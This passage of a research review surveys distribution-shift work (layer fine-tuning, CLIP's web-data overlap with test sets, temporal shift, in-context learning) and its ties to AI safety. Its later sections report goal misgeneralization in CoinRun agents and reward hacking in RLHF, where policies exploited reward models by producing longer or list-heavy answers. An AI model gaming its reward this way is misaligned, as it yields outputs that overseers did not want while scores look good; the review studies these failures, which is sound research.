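The layers that helped most on one dataset did little on the other. This fits the shifts, because hospitals differ in the color and lighting of their slides, and regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings. The result also limits the earlier finding of Rosenfeld and colleagues that retraining the final layer recovers most of the lost accuracy. On FMoW, retraining that layer added 1.4 points on average, while retraining the last three added 9.4.

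Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to less forgetting, since updating every layer on only a few new examples also overwrites knowledge that was still correct. They proved that, in an idealized two-layer network, updating only the first layer can reach zero error where updating both layers does not. The most extreme case came from an experiment without labels, in which a model adapted continually to a series of corrupted photos, one at a time. Updating all the weights reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

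In practice, one has to know which layers to update. An automatic rule based on gradient size did better than updating every layer, but worse than choosing the best layers by hand. The advantage also shrinks as the number of labeled examples grows.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Neither method explains why CLIP was robust in the first place. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues traced the cause to its training data rather than the use of captions, the training objective or the number of images. Varied web data might teach a model features that also work on unfamiliar images, or the web might already contain the kinds of images that the tests use. For example, ImageNet-Sketch tests OOD performance for a model that has seen almost nothing but photos, but it may not do so for a model trained on web data, which includes many sketches.

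In one of the 2023 talks, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation. They found that LAION-400M, a public web dataset for training CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Accuracy was 69% on sketches with a near-duplicate and 35% on those with no close match. This difference alone proves little, because sketches with many copies online may also be easier to recognize.

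They therefore removed images and trained CLIP again from scratch. Similarity here means the cosine similarity $s$ between the features that an existing CLIP model computes for two images. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image $x$ that was closer still:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } \quad s(t,x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z) \quad \text{for some test image } t$$

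The training set began as 201 million images from ImageNet and a deduplicated version of LAION. After filtering, the closest remaining image to any test sketch was no closer than the closest image in ImageNet.

| Images deleted | Number | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 |
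| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images closest to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on them by only 5.4 points. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would score about 14% on the sketches. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain a small part of CLIP's lead, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the training data.

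Scale can't be the whole explanation either. In another experiment, CLIP trained on only the 100 million images most similar to the six test sets did about as well as CLIP trained on all 200 million. Selecting images by their similarity to the test sets is not a way to build a robust model, but the result suggests that the other half of the web data contributed almost nothing to these scores.

The procedure also left many sketches in the training data. For example, it might delete a sketch of a dog that was close to a test image but keep a sketch of a cat. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured true OOD performance, because they had no reliable way to find every sketch.

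A partly overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labeled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (such as drawings and paintings), then trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a cautious count, at least 6.4% of the 187 million web images left after the earlier deletions were renditions, or about 12 million. ImageNet's training set had at least 0.4%, or about 5,000. The earlier experiment had matched the two datasets on how similar their closest image was to each test sketch, but not on how many drawings they contained.

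"In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization" found that CLIP did much worse on renditions when trained only on natural images, 57 million of them. The paper concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

That wording is a little strong, but the follow-up does undercut the main conclusion of the 2023 talk. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP can classify a drawing without having been trained on it, or even on any drawing of the same object, as long as its training data included plenty of drawings. This is useful to someone who wants to classify drawings, and the source of the ability hardly matters to them. But it makes a high score on ImageNet-Sketch poor evidence of how well CLIP classifies images that are rare on the web. Zero-shot CLIP scores under 30% on satellite and camera-trap photos, which is consistent with this, although those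 tasks are also hard for other reasons.

### Photos from later years

A web dataset, however broad, contains nothing created after it was collected. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023), another of the 2023 talks, added dates to 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from 2014 to 2022. It then tested how well existing models match images to captions in data from different years.

OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose training data end in 2020, scored about 8% lower in accuracy than newer OpenCLIP models on image-text pairs from 2021–2022. The OpenCLIP models did about as well on recent pairs as on older ones. Some of them were trained on data from the same web pool as the test, which may have helped them, but that advantage should apply to the older pairs too. OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the others on the standard ImageNet shifts, so those tests did not reveal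 their weakness on newer data.

When the task was to recognize ImageNet's classes in newer photos, the average loss was about 1%, though it was about 4% for motor vehicles. Older and newer models were similarly robust on photos from Flickr. The gap between them was widest on captions that mention COVID-19, a subject the older models had had little chance to learn about. Koh and colleagues had also found small losses on later years of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Together, these results suggest that the passage of time harms performance mainly when new things appear.

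Regular retraining can keep a model up to date, but training one large OpenCLIP model had taken about a month on 400 processors. Garg and colleagues instead continued training the latest version of the model each year on a mix of the new data and all the old data. This worked nearly as well as retraining from scratch and needed about 2.5 times less computation. The method requires developers to keep the old data, but storage costs or deletion rules may prevent that.

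### Learning a task from the prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This in-context learning might offer a way around distribution shift, since a user could show the model examples from the new situation. With a commercial model, however, it is hard to know whether a task is new, because few outsiders know what was in the training data.

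Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, in *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?*, a poster at the 2023 workshop, avoided this problem by using mathematical functions instead of language. They published a longer version as *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of inputs and outputs

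$$x_1, f(x_1),\; x_2, f(x_2),\; \dots,\; x_n, f(x_n),\; x_{n+1}$$

and had it predict $f(x_{n+1})$. Each sequence used a new function $f$ from one of a few known families, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had and had not seen.

It did very well within those families. One model was trained on an equal mixture of dense linear functions, with 20 nonzero coefficients, and sparse ones, with only two. Given 16 examples, it predicted each kind about as well as a model trained only on that kind. In effect, it identified the family from the examples and then fitted a function from that family. A model trained only on the sparse functions did badly on the dense ones, although both kinds are linear.

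The model had more trouble with combinations. After training on straight lines and sine waves, it could continue either, but it could continue a weighted sum of the two reasonably well only when one part dominated. When both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic and did not fit even the examples in the prompt. It failed in similar ways on sine waves with frequencies far above or below those common in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on any general ability to learn.

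The model had only 9.5 million parameters and was not trained on language, so the result doesn't show how often a large language model will fail on a new task. The result is useful because it distinguishes learning a new task from recognizing an old one, which look the same from outside.

Later work is more encouraging. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes training transformers on linear functions whose coefficients pointed in a limited range of directions. A transformer trained on a narrow range learned only the tasks in that range, but one trained on a wide enough range could handle linear functions in every direction, including those it had never seen. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, derived conditions under which a very simple transformer generalizes in a similar way.

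But *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* supports the more pessimistic view. In its tests of GPT-2 on unfamiliar functions, the model behaved as if it were choosing a function of a kind it had already learned and adjusting it to fit the examples. These results are compatible because diverse training can help a model generalize within one family of functions, well beyond the examples it has seen, and this is a smaller step than combining two families into a third.

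### Results since 2023

Public results on WILDS have changed little since the last workshop. In 2026 the WILDS home page still presented the 2021 release with unlabeled data as its update. The best iWildCam score in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an unofficial list of results, was 46.0, from FLYP, a 2022 method that fine-tunes CLIP by matching images with captions, as in pretraining. The lack of change probably means that researchers stopped reporting results on WILDS, not that models stopped improving.

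Scores on iWildCam rose substantially, but the gap between familiar and new cameras remained large. Standard training in the original benchmark scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones, while FLYP scored 59.9 and 46.0. The score on new cameras had risen by 15 points, almost to the original model's score on familiar ones, but the gap had narrowed only from 16.0 to 13.9 points. Most of the gain came from a better model overall, since ordinary fine-tuning of a large CLIP model already reached 41.4 on the new cameras.

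Researchers have meanwhile paid more attention to whether the data in out-of-distribution (OOD) tests still fall outside the training distribution. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that even pretraining on ImageNet can leak information about the test domains, as can using test data to choose among models. The last author, Peng Cui, had been an invited speaker at the 2023 workshop. Leakage is a greater concern for models pretrained on much of the web, and developers often don't publish their pretraining data.

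Researchers have also tried to predict how well a model will do on new data before the data are labeled. *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets for comparing ten such methods. Wortsman and colleagues had found that models that looked equally good on ImageNet differed by up to 8 points under shift, a problem that a reliable prediction method would help with.

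## The series, other robustness workshops and AI safety

Several workshops in 2022 and 2023 covered much the same subject as DistShift. Three took place at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, and one at NeurIPS on the same day as the third DistShift workshop.

| Workshop | Date and conference | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Shift Happens | 22 July 2022, ICML | Test datasets and public challenges for image models |
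| Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS) | 23 July 2022, ICML | Which shifts occur in practice, and when a model can generalize under them |
| Spurious Correlations, Invariance and Stability (SCIS), second edition | 29 July 2023, ICML | Models that rely on irrelevant features |
| R0-FoMo | 15 December 2023, NeurIPS | Foundation models that receive few examples of a task, or none |

ICML's *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)* workshop (2022) leaned more toward theory than DistShift did. Its organizers invited papers on what existing methods implicitly assume and what makes a good benchmark, as well as papers that only assess earlier work. A typical problem in ICML's *The Second Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance and Stability* was an X-ray model that relies on the type of scanner or on technicians' marks.

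Many of the same people took part in these workshops. ICML's *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)* program lists Elan Rosenfeld and Andrej Risteski, two of the researchers behind DARE, among the organizers. The ShiftHappens (2022) schedule includes talks by Chelsea Finn and Ludwig Schmidt, and Schmidt also spoke at SCIS and DistShift in 2023.

Two of these workshops mentioned safety explicitly. SCIS held a panel on "The Future of Generalization: Scale, Safety and Beyond", and the R0-FoMo call for papers from NeurIPS (2023) listed safety and alignment to human preferences among its topics.

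A returning series had no guaranteed place at NeurIPS. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (2023) that the conference accepted 58 of 167 workshop proposals that year. They listed relying too heavily on a series' past success as a common weakness in proposals.

### Distribution shift as a safety problem

AI safety researchers had identified distribution shift as a problem years before the first DistShift workshop. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot trained in factories. In an office, it might use chemicals that are far too harsh or, never having encountered a pet, wash one with soap. They wanted a model under distribution shift to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

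The second requirement matters because people tend to check only the cases that a model marks as uncertain. If a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, a doctor may never review it. Amodei and colleagues also described an agent that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region needs more electricity.

They considered several remedies, one of which assumes that only the inputs change. If $p_0$ is the training distribution and $p^*$ the new one, this assumption, called covariate shift, is

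$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

A developer can then give each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. If night photos are ten times as common in use as in training, each one counts ten times. But the estimates become extremely noisy unless the two distributions are close. The developer also can't check the assumption without correct answers from the new setting, which are usually unavailable. If a hospital changed its definition of a diagnosis, for example, the assumption would fail without the developer noticing.

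WILDS scores cover only the first requirement, since they measure a model's errors but not whether it gave any warning of them. The DistShift program was broader, and the NeurIPS list of its 2021 posters includes work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs and on whether a fine-tuned model's confidence stays accurate in a new domain.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cited WILDS as an existing robustness benchmark but asked for tests with rarer and more extreme events. For example, a stop sign may be printed on a shirt, or a traffic officer may hold it upside down, in which case a car should ignore it. WILDS's design largely excludes such cases because each dataset needs training data from several similar domains, such as slides from several hospitals. Developers can't collect examples of several once-in-a-century disasters in the same way.

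Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted more research on "competent errors". Their example is a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but selects the wrong destination.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced errors of this kind in simple video games. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent in a new environment may lose its skills and do nothing useful. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal.

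Langosco and colleagues defined this by comparing two explanations for a sequence of actions $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the agent's actions if it is pursuing some reward function $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is their probability if it is following some fixed rule $d$ without pursuing a goal. The $\eta$ terms are the prior probabilities of each reward function and each rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities only for a small grid world. In the larger games, they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

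In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

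Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were placed.

Variety helped less in a maze game where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward did not show whether color or shape mattered.

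The test score falls in both kinds of failure, so it can't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. WILDS has no comparable measure, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to draw for classifiers. A camera-trap model that identifies animals by their background may be very good at recognizing backgrounds, but its score shows only that it often names the wrong animal.

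Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. This is plausible for agents that can make plans and act on them, although the games don't test it. For a system with a narrow task, ordinary incompetence can be just as harmful, as the power grid example suggests.

It may also be possible to correct an agent's goal without new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, with no reward information there, and learned to pursue the coin. This resembles using unlabeled data from new domains, which had mixed results on WILDS.

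### Safety in the DistShift program

The 2023 call did not mention AI safety. Its examples of affected fields were biomedicine, wildlife conservation, sustainable development, robotics, education and criminal justice. But the NeurIPS workshop's organizers described reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make language models helpful and harmless, as an attempt to address a distribution shift. A language model learns from web text, which is quite different from the answers its users want, and training on people's ratings moves it toward those answers.

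Koh and colleagues acknowledge funding for WILDS from an Open Philanthropy Project award and a US National Science Foundation grant. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety research, but the acknowledgments do not give the purpose of its award. Koh and colleagues also thank Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt for advice. Both co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

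Hendrycks and Steinhardt also had a poster at the first workshop, *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), whose full title included the word "safety". It tried to improve five properties of image classifiers at once, whereas earlier methods had often improved one while worsening another. For example, training a model to resist deliberate attacks tended to make it worse at ordinary classification.

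PixMix blends training photos with pictures that have complex structure but belong to no class. The researchers collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate particular parts of a neural network. The method first alters half of the photos at random, for example by rotating them. It then puts each photo through up to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the photo, by addition or multiplication, with either a collected picture or an altered copy of the photo itself. Each photo keeps its original label.

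The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. AugMix is an earlier method that mixes altered copies of a photo, and Outlier Exposure trains a model to be uncertain about unusual images. Lower numbers are better except in the last row.

| Measure | Standard training | AugMix | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted photos, such as blurred ones (%) | 50.0 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 30.5 |
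| Changes of prediction between nearly identical frames (%) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Error under deliberate attack (%) | 96.8 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 92.9 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (%) | 31.2 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Detection of images from unknown classes (AUROC, %) | 77.7 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 89.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues called PixMix the first method to improve all five measures substantially. AugMix also improved all five on this dataset, but by less, and it worsened the detection of unknown classes on the simpler CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure was slightly better than PixMix at detection but needs a large collection of unusual images.

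"Substantially" is too strong for the attacks. They changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 255, and the PixMix model still misclassified 92.9% of the photos.

The improvements in confidence and detection are more relevant to safety because they address the second requirement of Amodei and colleagues. But the corruptions are synthetic, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a new hospital. The five measures also apply to image classifiers and do not test what goal an agent pursues.

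### Reward models and the shift that training causes

A poster at the 2023 workshop came closer to the safety problems of language models. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues) studied reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a text. Developers use these predictions in place of human ratings when they train a language model. The experiments described here are from a longer version, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). Jacob Eisenstein was also one of the workshop's organizers.

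A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. For a prompt $x$, it gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$p(y_1 \prec y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to produce answers with high scores without moving too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{sft}}$:

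$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model has moved, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Training changes the language model's answers, so it creates a distribution shift for the reward model that scores them. Training also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Safety researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. WILDS does not include such feedback loops.

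To see how much reward models differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same ratings, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models performed almost identically on held-out data. When summarizing Reddit posts was the task, the largest models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

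The reward models disagreed much more when they were used to pick the best of several new answers. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant's replies. The answers a reward model ranked highest also scored much lower with models from other pretraining runs than with models from its own. The gap did not disappear as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

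Choosing the best of $n$ answers causes only a limited shift, with a KL divergence from the original model of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for 64 answers. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further. The reward models' rankings agreed less and less as training proceeded, especially when the penalty was weak.

One remedy is to combine several reward models, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of five, using a larger reward model as the judge. When a single reward model was used to choose the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's output in 85.3% of cases. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90.0%. The judge was trained on the same ratings, so it probably shared some of their errors. A separate language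 model, used as a second judge, detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, but it also rated the ensembles above single reward models.

Even the most varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the rating data. Summaries became twice as long. Models trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

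An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree about it. In the rating data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, so all the reward models could learn to favor length. Training then produced summaries much longer than the ones people had rated, and all the reward models kept rewarding the extra length.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, 2023), from another NeurIPS workshop that year, reported better results. Cautious use of an ensemble "practically eliminates" overoptimization when choosing among several answers and, with a small KL penalty, also prevented it in reinforcement learning. A likely reason for the difference is that Coste's experiments used artificial preference labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ratings. Artificial labels let researchers measure the true reward exactly, but they may omit the misleading patterns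 in human ratings that all reward models learn. The result with human ratings is therefore probably the better guide to practice.

### Whether these are the same problem

Whether research on distribution shift counts as safety research depends partly on how broadly one defines safety. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) surveyed formal connections between the two fields, dividing safety into security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy (wider access to AI and AI research). One connection is between selection bias and data pruning, in which developers try to train a model on a small part of a dataset so that it still works well on the whole. Pruning reduces the computation needed for training, so more researchers can build and examine models. The mathematical connection is real, but it contributes to safety indirectly and has little to do with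 agents that pursue the wrong goal.

The experiments on coins and reward models are stronger evidence of a common problem. In both, the training data were compatible with several kinds of behavior that differed only in new situations. The same was true of the CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned, some of which performed similarly on ImageNet but differently under distribution shift. Similar remedies can also help. Training on more varied levels improved the CoinRun agents, much as more diverse training data had helped the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested.

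Accuracy benchmarks are still a poor way to look for wrong goals. They need labeled examples of the new situation, but safety researchers worry most about situations nobody has anticipated. They also test one prediction at a time. A tumor classifier may make more mistakes at a new hospital, but it doesn't take a series of actions toward the wrong end. A good WILDS score is evidence that a model will remain accurate under a similar shift, but very weak evidence about what an agent will try to do. A more direct test would apply the training methods that do well on WILDS to agents and count how often those agents skip the coin.
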